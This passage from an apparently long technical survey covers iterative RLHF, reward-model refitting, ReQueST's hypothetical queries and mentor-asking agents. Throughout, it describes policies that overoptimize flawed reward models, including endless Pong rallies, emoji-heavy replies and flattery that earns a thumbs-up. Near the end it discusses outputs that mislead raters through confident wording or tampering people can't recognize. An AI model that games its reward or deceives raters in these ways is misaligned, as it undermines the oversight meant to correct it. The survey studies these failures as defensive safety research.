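3. Developers build a training set $D_k$ from some or all of $\tilde D_1,\dots,\tilde D_k$.
4. They fit a new human model $\tilde m_k$ to $D_k$, starting from the same language model every time.
5. They combine $\tilde m_1,\dots,\tilde m_k$ into a single scorer, $m_k$.
6. They choose a starting policy and train it to raise $m_k$, less a KL penalty. The result is $\pi_k$.

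In this version, raters judge whatever the latest policy writes, with no detector to pick out novel outputs. They still see novel outputs because the policy has changed since the last round. A developer with a selection rule would apply it between steps 1 and 2.

Step 3 doesn't specify which ratings to use. Developers can use all of them, only the newest, or a sample of fixed size from every round. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines a round in the usual way, by adding the new ratings to all the earlier ones. Keeping all the ratings takes no extra human time, but it makes each refit longer. With 1,000 ratings per round, four refits process 10,000 ratings in total, compared with 4,000 if each refit uses only the newest.

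Old and new ratings can show opposite preferences. Suppose raters picked the longer summary in 70% of 900 old comparisons of ordinary summaries, but in only 20% of 100 new comparisons of very long ones. A human model that is too simple to learn that length helps up to a point and then hurts will apply one length preference to all summaries. If it is fitted to all 1,000 picks, it predicts that the longer summary wins 65% of the time, so the policy keeps adding length. If it is fitted to only the 100 new picks, it predicts 20% and favors brevity even where raters want more detail.

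A larger human model can fit both patterns, but it needs both sets of ratings. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which used no human raters, mixed old comparisons to prevent forgetting with new ones to keep up with the policy. Size also matters because retraining can reinforce errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) found in small-scale experiments that this was especially likely when the human model lacked the capacity to represent true quality.

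For step 5, the simplest choice is to use the newest human model and discard the rest. Developers can also average the scores of all the models so far, or take the lowest score:

$$m_k(y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde m_i(y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad m_k(y)=\min_{i\le k}\tilde m_i(y)$$

If the models from three rounds score the garbled summary at 4.0, −1.6 and −1.4, the average is 0.33, so part of the first model's error remains. Taking the minimum, −1.6, removes it. But if the first model underrated a summary with a results table, and the three scores are 0.2, 2.4 and 2.5, the minimum is 0.2 and the policy isn't rewarded for using tables. Taking the average or the minimum also requires every old model to score every output. Averaging the models' weights instead takes less compute, because it leaves only one model to run.

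In step 6, developers can restart from $\pi_0$, continue from $\pi_{k-1}$, or start somewhere between. If $\theta$ stands for a policy's weights, the in-between option is

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Setting $\eta$ to 0 restarts the policy every round, and setting it to 1 continues training from the previous round's policy. Restarting discards earlier training, along with any undesirable behavior the policy learned. If training continues and the KL penalty measures distance from each round's starting point, the policy can drift further from $\pi_0$ every round.

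### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues brought this loop into deep learning in 2017, scaling up an approach that earlier researchers had tried on smaller problems. They ran three processes at the same time instead of dividing training into rounds. One process let the agent act and trained it on the predicted rewards. A second chose pairs of clips from the agent's recent behavior and sent them to a person to compare. A third fitted the human model to the comparisons collected so far and passed the updated model back to the first.

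The human model was an average of three predictors, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent. For the Atari games, people first compared 500 pairs of clips of random play, and the program trained the predictors on these before the agent began learning. This lowered the risk that the agent would learn something bad from an untrained predictor and never unlearn it. The rate of queries to people then fell during training. In the Atari games it was roughly proportional to $5/(T+5)$, where $T$ is the number of frames played in millions, so when training ended at 50 million frames, the rate was about an eleventh of what it had been at the start. The Atari predictors also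 used only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In these tests, a program answered the queries according to each task's true reward. It gave 700 answers per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. The results are averages over five runs for robotics and three for Atari.

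Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. The predictor captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes led to bizarre behavior. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This may be because an untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips contain many lost points and very few winning shots. A rater shown one of these rallies next to a winning shot would have known to prefer the winning shot, but by then raters were no longer comparing clips.

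Choosing queries on which the predictors disagreed helped in some tasks and hurt in others, so the experiments are stronger evidence for collecting ratings throughout training than for choosing queries this way.

On most Atari games, ratings from real people were somewhat less useful than synthetic ratings from a program, and often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work, which could concentrate the ratings on whatever the agent was doing when contractors worked fastest. Collecting ratings in separate rounds avoids this last problem, because the policy stays fixed while people rate its outputs.

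### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues compared the choices in steps 3, 5 and 6. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their human models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters from AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for simulating human feedback, stood in for the raters. In each round, the simulated rater compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Every setup ran for four rounds with eight random seeds, except one that had four seeds because computing time was limited.

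The researchers tracked the policy's scores from the human model and the simulated rater on 2,000 unseen instructions. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it did little to prevent overoptimization.

In the first round, the policy's score with the simulated rater collapsed once its KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original stayed above zero even at high KL, whichever ratings their human models were trained on. Pooling all the ratings worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round.

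Much of the pooled human model's advantage probably comes from the number of ratings. By the fourth round, it had four times as many as the others. When it was trained on a sample from all the rounds that was the same size as one round's ratings, it did only slightly better than a model trained on the newest ratings alone, which suggests that variety across rounds mattered less than quantity. The practical case for pooling still holds, since the developer has already paid for the old ratings.

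Each round narrowed the gap between the human model's scores and the simulated rater's, but by less than the round before. In most setups the gains were small after three rounds, and in all of them some overoptimization remained after four.

Average scores also miss part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two models' scores using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Within each round, the discrepancy fell at first and then rose at high KL, most rapidly in the first round, so the human model was still least reliable in the region the policy was moving into.

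Combining human models worked less well than pooling the ratings. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one improved a great deal and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

The starting policy made a large difference. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average score with the simulated rater did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted each round kept improving with the same method of sampling ratings, so the failure came from the starting point. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to a loss of entropy, meaning that after prolonged training the policy's outputs vary so little that even a better human model has few alternatives to reward. When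 training started from a point between the old and new policies, scores improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most severely did not recover.

Repeatedly retraining the human model on new ratings is not guaranteed to converge. A human model is "performatively stable" if developers can train a policy against it, collect ratings of that policy's outputs, refit the model to those ratings and get the same model back. Repeated refitting is known to converge quickly to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change to the human model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that policy training generally violates this condition.

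For example, suppose the original policy uses two styles of summary equally often, and the human model scores them at 2.40 and 2.38. A refit then lowers the first score to 2.37. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the best policy uses the first style 55% of the time before the refit and 48% after. With a penalty of 0.0001, it goes from using the first style nearly always to nearly never, so the next round's ratings would be almost entirely of summaries in the other style.

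A human model is stable when it predicts the raters' verdicts on the outputs its own policy produces. A stable model could still be wrong, because the raters may be mistaken about those outputs and the model would then repeat their mistakes.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment can't show what happens in that case, because their simulated rater defines true quality, as the gold model does in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the 7-billion-parameter model rates confident wrong answers highly, a policy that learns to give them counts as an improvement. The results show that repeated rounds shrink $m - v$, but they don't measure $v - q$. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the preference data carried a bias. Pooling the data and restarting the policy did not stop the bias from growing in the second and third rounds, although the fifth round largely suppressed it.

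### Updating after every batch

Shorter rounds leave the policy less time to exploit each human model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared three schedules at Google DeepMind, using a language model with 9 billion parameters:

- The offline schedule collects every comparison from the original policy, then fits the human model once and trains the policy once.
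- The periodic schedule collects 25,600 comparisons at a time, pools them with the earlier ones, and retrains both models from their original state.
- The online schedule adjusts both models after every 64 comparisons and never restarts either.

Periodic training performs better with shorter rounds, but each round retrains two models from scratch, so very short rounds take too much compute. Online training avoids this extra compute, but a common problem is that performance improves for a while and then crashes. Developers can return to a version from before the crash or slow the learning, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies reduced performance.

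Their fix is a small change to the training signal. For a pair of responses, the basic signal for each one is the predicted probability $p$ that a rater would prefer it, minus one half. If the human model gives the first response a 77% chance, the signals are +0.27 and −0.27, so training makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The fix adds a small positive constant $\epsilon$ to both:

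$$\text{signal}=p-\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.02, for instance, the signals become +0.29 and −0.25. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. With these changes, online training no longer crashed.

The online method did much better than offline training with the same number of comparisons. A version that also chose its queries by uncertainty needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would grow to a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons, but their projection extends a fitted curve well beyond the data.

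How far the policy moves between corrections may explain why these results differ from those of Wolf and colleagues, whose continued policies never recovered. Wolf and colleagues trained their policies for 6,000 steps against each human model, while the online policies got new ratings after every small batch.

Asghari and colleagues also used a simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and they evaluated the final policies with the same simulator. The simulator could respond immediately, but with human raters, using all 200,000 prompts in batches of 64 would mean stopping more than 3,000 times to wait for answers.

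### Rounds with human raters at AI companies

Companies have collected repeated rounds of human ratings for years. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that their human models became less reliable for high-scoring outputs, and attributed this to having too few ratings of them. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new human models and policies on a weekly schedule.

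Training tends to make a policy's outputs more alike, which would leave raters with little to compare. So the team gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different stages of training.

A controlled experiment tested whether the new ratings helped because of where they came from or only because there were more of them. Two policies trained against separate human models, each fitted to about 44,000 comparisons, with only the source of the compared responses differing. For the first policy, all the responses came from early models. For the second, the comparisons were divided evenly among responses from early models, responses that a human model had picked as the best of several, and responses from policies from the repeated rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is better evidence than any simulation that the loop works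 with real people, but because crowdworkers also supplied the training ratings, the experiment can't reveal mistakes that most of them share.

The ratings also became harder to predict. The final human model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between responses from early models, 70% of those between picked responses, and 67% of those between responses from the repeated rounds. As outputs improve, the differences between them become subtler, which may be one reason that later rounds bring smaller gains.

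Another problem at Anthropic shows that extra ratings help only if raters are asked to judge the right thing. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to every sensitive question, such as telling anyone who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. These policies already scored near the top of the harmlessness range in the rated data. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because crowdworkers had been asked to choose the more harmful of two responses. The human model therefore learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for ordinary help, and planned to collect ratings in which people choose the best response instead.

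*RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites Anthropic's project and Meta's Llama 2 as demonstrations that repeated rounds can greatly improve a model. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applied the same method to an agent that people asked to build towers. The first round used 55,000 episodes. The second added new ratings to the old ones and trained a new agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process rather than an algorithm run once.

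Some developers don't collect new ratings. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained its policy against a reward model that another group had released. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used tasks whose answers a program can check, so its reinforcement learning needed no human model.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of repeated human ratings. It describes 15 versions of a Meta chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team sampled conversations, and trained annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The team then refitted the human model on all the ratings so far and trained a new policy, starting again from Llama 3.1.

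Nie and colleagues measured how well four successive human models predicted the annotators' choices in four batches of ratings from late 2024. In these batches, annotators judged the last reply in a finished conversation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Human model uses ratings up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
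| September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each human model was only slightly better than guessing on the next batch of ratings, about a month later. Adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy on it to between 72% and 74% and hardly changed accuracy on the older batches. When annotators rated replies while chatting with the model, accuracy on unseen batches was even lower than before, between 50% and 55%. The policy's changes may not be the only cause of the low accuracy on new batches, since users and the product also changed between batches. Nie and colleagues credit consistent instructions to annotators for the lack of conflict between old and new ratings.

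It can be hard to tell whether a refit has helped, because individual ratings are noisy. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair. After the human model was trained on pairs with unanimous ratings, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed, but stayed at 59.0% when measured against one randomly chosen annotator's pick.

Refitting the human model each round did not prevent overoptimization within a round. For every new version, the team measured how often the human model preferred its replies to the previous version's. On user conversations, successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. It also used far more emojis. In a week-long test with real users, a measure of how many people engaged barely changed, and a measure of how much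 they engaged fell by 2.9%.

After that, the team aimed for a win rate of about 60% and treated anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement began to rise again. The limit works somewhat like a KL penalty that resets each round, since it stops training before the policy gets too far from the outputs people have rated. The limit is a rule of thumb based on eight public releases, only one of which failed this way.

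Meta's results measure how much people used the product, not the quality of the replies. Nie and colleagues saw the difference when they trained separate models to predict users' reactions. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a policy could get a high predicted reaction by flattering them. The team did not train the policy directly on those predictions, and used them only to help rank replies for the policy's training data.

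## Asking people about unfamiliar situations before the agent acts

Every version of the loop so far collects ratings after the policy has produced an output. This works for summaries, because a rater can reject a bad one before anybody relies on it. It works badly for an agent that drives a car or chooses drug doses, because raters can't label a fatal mistake until the agent has made one, and faster retraining doesn't change that.

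Developers can get the ratings earlier by asking people about imagined behavior while the agent is still in training. Alternatively, the agent can stop when it reaches an unfamiliar situation and ask what to do.

### Asking about imagined behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving. At the start, the agent knows neither which states are unsafe nor how its actions change the world. The method goes as follows:

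1. The agent takes random actions in a training environment, and developers fit a generative model to the results. This model predicts what each action leads to, and it gives any trajectory $\tau$ a probability $p(\tau)$.
2. A program searches for trajectories that would be useful to ask about. It scores usefulness with an acquisition function, $J(\tau)$.
3. A user labels every step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
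4. Developers retrain the human model on all the labels so far and go back to step 2, until the user is satisfied with its predictions.
5. The agent goes to work. It uses the generative model to predict where different sequences of actions lead, and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

The human model is an ensemble that averages the predictions of four classifiers to get the probability of each label. In one task, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the ensemble gives a step an 80% chance of being good, a 10% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe, its expected value is 0.8 − 1.0, or −0.2, so the agent would choose a neutral step instead.

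In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory that maximizes

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory must be. Suppose one trajectory has a usefulness of 2.0 and a log-probability of −10, and another has 1.2 and −4. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the totals are 1.0 and 0.8, so the program picks the more useful trajectory. With $\lambda$ at 0.2 they are 0 and 0.4, so it picks the more realistic one.

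Reddy and colleagues used four acquisition functions and generated a separate trajectory for each. One of their tasks was a map with a goal and a trap, which shows what each function contributes:

| The program searches for | Purpose | Where it looked on the map |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement in the ensemble | Get labels that will change the human model | The edges of the goal and the trap |
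| High predicted reward | Find behavior that the human model overrates | An empty corner beyond the goal, then the goal |
| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behavior | The trap |
| Distance from labeled trajectories | Cover the whole range of behavior | The corners of the map |

The empty corner is an example of an error that the method corrected before any agent acted on it. The human model started with a few demonstrations that moved up and to the right toward the goal, so it predicted even higher reward farther in that direction. The search for high predicted reward led to the corner, and the error disappeared after the user labeled the corner neutral.

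The agent started far from the trap in training, but in the test it started on the other side of the map and had to go around the trap to reach the goal. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines in which people judged only states the agent had visited. One baseline's agent pursued the predicted reward, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, and the other's moved at random. Neither agent reached the trap during training, so their human models detected no unsafe states. In the test, these agents fell into the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal. ReQueST's human model detected every unsafe state, although its agent had visited none of them, and the agent never fell into the trap.

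This is a favorable test for the method. The researchers hand-coded the rules of movement, so the generative model had nothing to learn, and a query could place the agent anywhere on the map. A simulated user always gave the correct label. When the agent started in the same place at test time as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Imagined queries are useful mainly for situations that the agent's ordinary behavior does not reach.

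ReQueST also beat the baselines on the other two tasks, handwritten digits and a car racing video game. In the racing game, the generative model learned to predict images, and unrealistic trajectories were hard to interpret. The best setting allowed only trajectories that were physically possible according to the model. Leaving out the search for low predicted reward hurt performance most in this game, because the car rarely left the road without that search.

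### Imagined behavior with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with human contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe, and the researchers trained a simulator on the recordings. Contractors then watched short clips from the simulator and drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was. In only ten hours, they drew 500 curves for clips of random actions and 200 for clips that the program had optimized for very high or very low predicted reward.

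The resulting agent ate two apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. When the researchers removed the recordings of falls and repeated the whole procedure, the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had given low values to moments near the edge, so the agent could learn to stay away without an example of a fall.

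Some dangers have no visible signs beforehand. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the cup drops.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, object that ReQueST's search takes a lot of computation and keeps the user involved for a long time. They instead let the user drive for a few minutes in a learned simulator of the racing game, where crashes are harmless. The user then compares pairs of clips of these drives and notes whether safety was the reason for each choice.

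A user's reason for a preference changes the human model's training target. With one suggested weighting, the target for an ordinary preference is a 75% chance of that choice, which corresponds to a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points. For a preference based on safety, the target is 100%, so training keeps increasing the lead. In experiments with real users, safety reasons could make the agent safer in the respects that users had named, but sometimes made it perform worse or less safe in other ways. Having the user drive also took much less computing time than a search. But users demonstrate only the dangers they think of, while ReQueST's search can find errors that nobody had anticipated.

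Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, create imagined trajectories without a simulator. Their program describes each trajectory by a few totals, such as the number of critical cases in a pandemic and the strictness of the lockdown, and draws these numbers at random from plausible ranges. The preferences between trajectories came from a known reward function or a language model, so the experiments don't show whether people can judge such abstract cases. With preferences from the known function, the method matched or beat approaches that use preferences between real trajectories.

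### Stopping to ask a mentor

Developers can't anticipate every situation, so an agent may meet something new once it is in use. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help when this happens. The mentor could be, for example, a doctor supervising an AI system that treats patients.

At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, and the payoff $\mu(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding one at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe at every step is the product of the payoffs, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without one.

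The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu(x_t,y_t)$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$. A good agent should have a total regret that approaches zero as $T$ grows, and it should ask about a smaller and smaller share of inputs.

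For this to be possible, the agent must be able to use an answer about one situation in another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the risk changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations.

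Even with this assumption, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of inputs is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the range of inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, with no pattern to which one. The other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges.

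Suppose a million inputs are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent may ask 1,000 times. If $L = 1$, the wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it must guess on about 900,000 inputs and is wrong on about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}$, or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

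### Learning the mentor's rule

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's rule has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can do much better when the mentor's rule belongs to a known, learnable class. One measure of learnability is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a rule producing every possible combination of actions. If this number is finite and the inputs don't concentrate too heavily in any small region, both the regret and the share of inputs on which the agent asks the mentor approach zero. An adversary can even choose the inputs if the class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension.

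Suppose an agent must choose a drug dose based only on a patient's kidney function, scored from 0 to 1. The mentor gives the standard dose above 0.40 and a reduced dose below it. The agent knows there is a single cutoff but not where it is. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, since no cutoff gives the standard dose to the patient with worse kidney function and the reduced dose to the one with better function.

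The agent follows its learned rule near past queries and asks the mentor everywhere else. Suppose it has asked about patients at 0.20, who got the reduced dose, and at 0.41 and 0.60, who got the standard dose, and it guesses that the cutoff is 0.30. For each new patient, the agent finds the nearest past query in which the mentor chose the dose the agent is about to give. If that query is more than 0.05 away, the agent asks the mentor.

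- For a patient at 0.62, the agent proposes the standard dose. The query at 0.60 is close enough, so it acts, correctly.
- For a patient at 0.33, the agent again proposes the standard dose, which is wrong. The nearest patient who got that dose is 0.08 away, so it asks. The mentor chooses the reduced dose, and the agent moves its estimate of the cutoff to 0.37.
- For a patient at 0.38, the agent proposes the standard dose and is wrong again. This time the query at 0.41 is only 0.03 away, so it acts. By local generalization, the mistake adds a risk of at most $0.03L$.

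So the agent can make an unnoticed mistake only in a situation close to one it has already asked about, where the mistake does little harm. To limit the number of mistakes, the agent uses Hedge, a standard algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers it when the rule's answer differs from the mentor's. The agent also asks the mentor at random times, so that Hedge can use answers about familiar situations too.

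As the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent uses a smaller distance threshold for deciding when to ask. With one-dimensional inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about $T^{1/3}$ mistakes, each adding a risk of at most $L\,T^{-2/3}$. Over a million steps, that is 100 mistakes at up to $L/10{,}000$ each, for a total risk of at most $L/100$. The number of queries grows as $T^{5/6}$, so the agent asks about 100,000 times in those million steps, or once every ten steps on average.

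These rates get much worse with more features, because the agent needs far more queries to have one near every possible input. With ten features instead of one, the same formulas give a query on 72% of steps, and the regret bound rises from $0.01L$ to $0.52L$. The guarantee still holds in the limit, but a bound that large is of little use for an agent with many inputs.

### When an action changes what comes next

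The 2024 result compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. This can make an agent look better than it is when an early mistake leads to a bad position, since the agent then only has to do as well as the mentor would from there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, with no resets.

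An agent cannot solve this problem without help. In an example called "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent does not know which is which. On its own, it can find out only by trying one, and by then the outcome is permanent. A mentor can tell it which action is good without anyone having to try either.

To extend the guarantee, the researchers split the regret into two parts. One part comes from the agent choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states it reaches. The other comes from the agent reaching worse states. If every action carries only a small extra chance of leading somewhere the mentor would not have gone, the agent's states stay close to the mentor's. Each step's reward is at most 1, so the total loss is at most $T+1$ times the sum of these risks. If that sum approaches zero, so does the average loss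 per step.

With one-dimensional inputs, the regret and the number of queries both grow as $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 for a million steps. With ten-dimensional inputs, the figure is about 530,000. The researchers acknowledge that in high dimensions their bounds are barely better than asking all the time, and suggest that a set of recorded examples could give the agent a better start.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) decides when to ask without measuring distances. Its actual rewards are between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible (this $L$ is unrelated to the constant above). Long experience makes it confident of high rewards in familiar situations, but it can't rule out a disaster in a new one. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. With $L$ at 99, a 2%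 chance of permanent disaster is enough, since $0.98 - 0.02\times 99 = -1$.

They prove that with a large enough $L$, the agent's own planning never causes a given simply describable event until a mentor has caused it. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor while asking less and less often. But it treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may also avoid harmless improvements that no mentor has tried. No computer can run the agent exactly, but *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* gives a condition under which an approximate version would make the same decisions about handing over control. If the predictor's probabilities may be off by $b$, the expected reward must differ from the threshold by more than $(L+1)b$ plus an allowance for planning errors. This margin grows with $L$, so a more cautious agent needs a more accurate predictor. With $L$ at 99 and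 $b$ at 0.01, for example, $(L+1)b$ is 1.

An agent without a mentor may still be able to abstain (do nothing). Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove in *Learning When Not to Learn* that such an agent can learn safely by acting only in situations close enough to familiar ones. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely find out whether acting would help, and the agent should always abstain.

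### What the guarantees assume

Local generalization can fail even when two situations look almost the same. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot is larger than 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm need different treatment, but an agent that compares only their sizes would treat them alike. A better description of the spots would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it does need to measure distances correctly, which the researchers compare to having a perfect detector of novel inputs. The novelty scores described earlier are far from perfect. In the dosing example, a score that ignored a patient's second drug would not prompt the agent to ask, even if the combination were dangerous.

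The mentor must also perform well, because regret measures only how far the agent falls short of the mentor. If the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent's chance approaches 90%. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee likewise depends on mentors who never cause the bad event, even when they take over partway through something another policy started.

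Asking people about imagined behavior requires a similar assumption. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognize unsafe states, or at least states close to unsafe ones. They consider this reasonable for current tasks, but warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that people can't recognize.

The same problem breaks a step in the mentor proof. Suppose the agent's requests leave out the kidney test, so every patient looks healthy and the mentor always chooses the standard dose. A cutoff of zero matches all of these answers. The agent learns this cutoff, collects queries across the whole range, and then rarely needs to ask. Its regret is zero when measured against the mentor's actual answers, but it gives every patient below 0.40 a different dose from the one the mentor would have chosen after seeing the test. If each wrong dose carries a 1% risk of death, the chance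 that a hundred such patients all survive is 37%.

The failing step is treating a nearby answer as evidence that an action is safe. Local generalization limits how much risk the agent adds by copying the mentor's answer from a similar case, but it does not limit the risk in the answer itself. If the requests mislead the mentor about only some patients, there may be no single cutoff that fits all the answers, and then the limit on the number of mistakes fails too. Asking more often would not help, because an agent that asked about every patient would still give every patient the standard dose.

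## When the flagged outputs mislead the people who rate them

Raters can misjudge flagged outputs when the request leaves out information they need, just as a mentor who never sees the kidney test gives wrong answers. The outputs are also harder to judge because they come from a policy trained to win approval.

The human model was meant to keep the policy away from live raters. Querying puts people back in front of the policy's outputs, and what they see is not a random sample. The argument for expecting trouble goes like this:

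1. Training raises predicted approval. An output can score high because it is good, because the human model is wrong about what raters would say, or because raters would judge it too favorably.
2. The detector flags outputs unlike any that people have rated, so no existing ratings show which explanation is right. Selection rules that favor outputs the policy is likely to use also tend to favor high scores.
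3. Raters reject the outputs that fooled only the human model.
4. Raters approve the good outputs, along with the bad ones that mislead them. Both kinds enter the training data with the same label.

A perfect human model would not solve this, because Gao and colleagues' formula for the human model's errors also applies one level up, to the raters' errors. Suppose the prediction always equals the verdict, and the verdict is true quality $q$ plus a rater error $e$. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of an output's lead that is real is, on average,

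$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If true quality has a variance of 1 and rater error has a variance of 0.1, on average 91% of one output's lead over another in the ratings reflects a real difference in quality. If the error variance rises to 1 on unfamiliar outputs, only half of the lead reflects a real difference.

The policy can learn to exploit only the predictable part of $e$. It can't exploit random lapses of attention, but raters' preference for confident wording affects thousands of old ratings, so the human model learns that preference and then rewards the policy for sounding confident.

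Some of the original protection survives, since raters usually judge a finished output and never talk to the policy.

### Why rater error may be larger on flagged outputs

Raters have less experience with flagged outputs. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters regular feedback on summaries of a familiar kind, but raters can't have received feedback on a kind of output that has only just appeared.

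Unfamiliar outputs can also take longer to check. A rater who needs two minutes for a paragraph may need ten for a table of forty numbers, and the rating budget may not cover the extra time. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that different raters can make the same mistakes. Adding more raters doesn't help if they all skip the same check.

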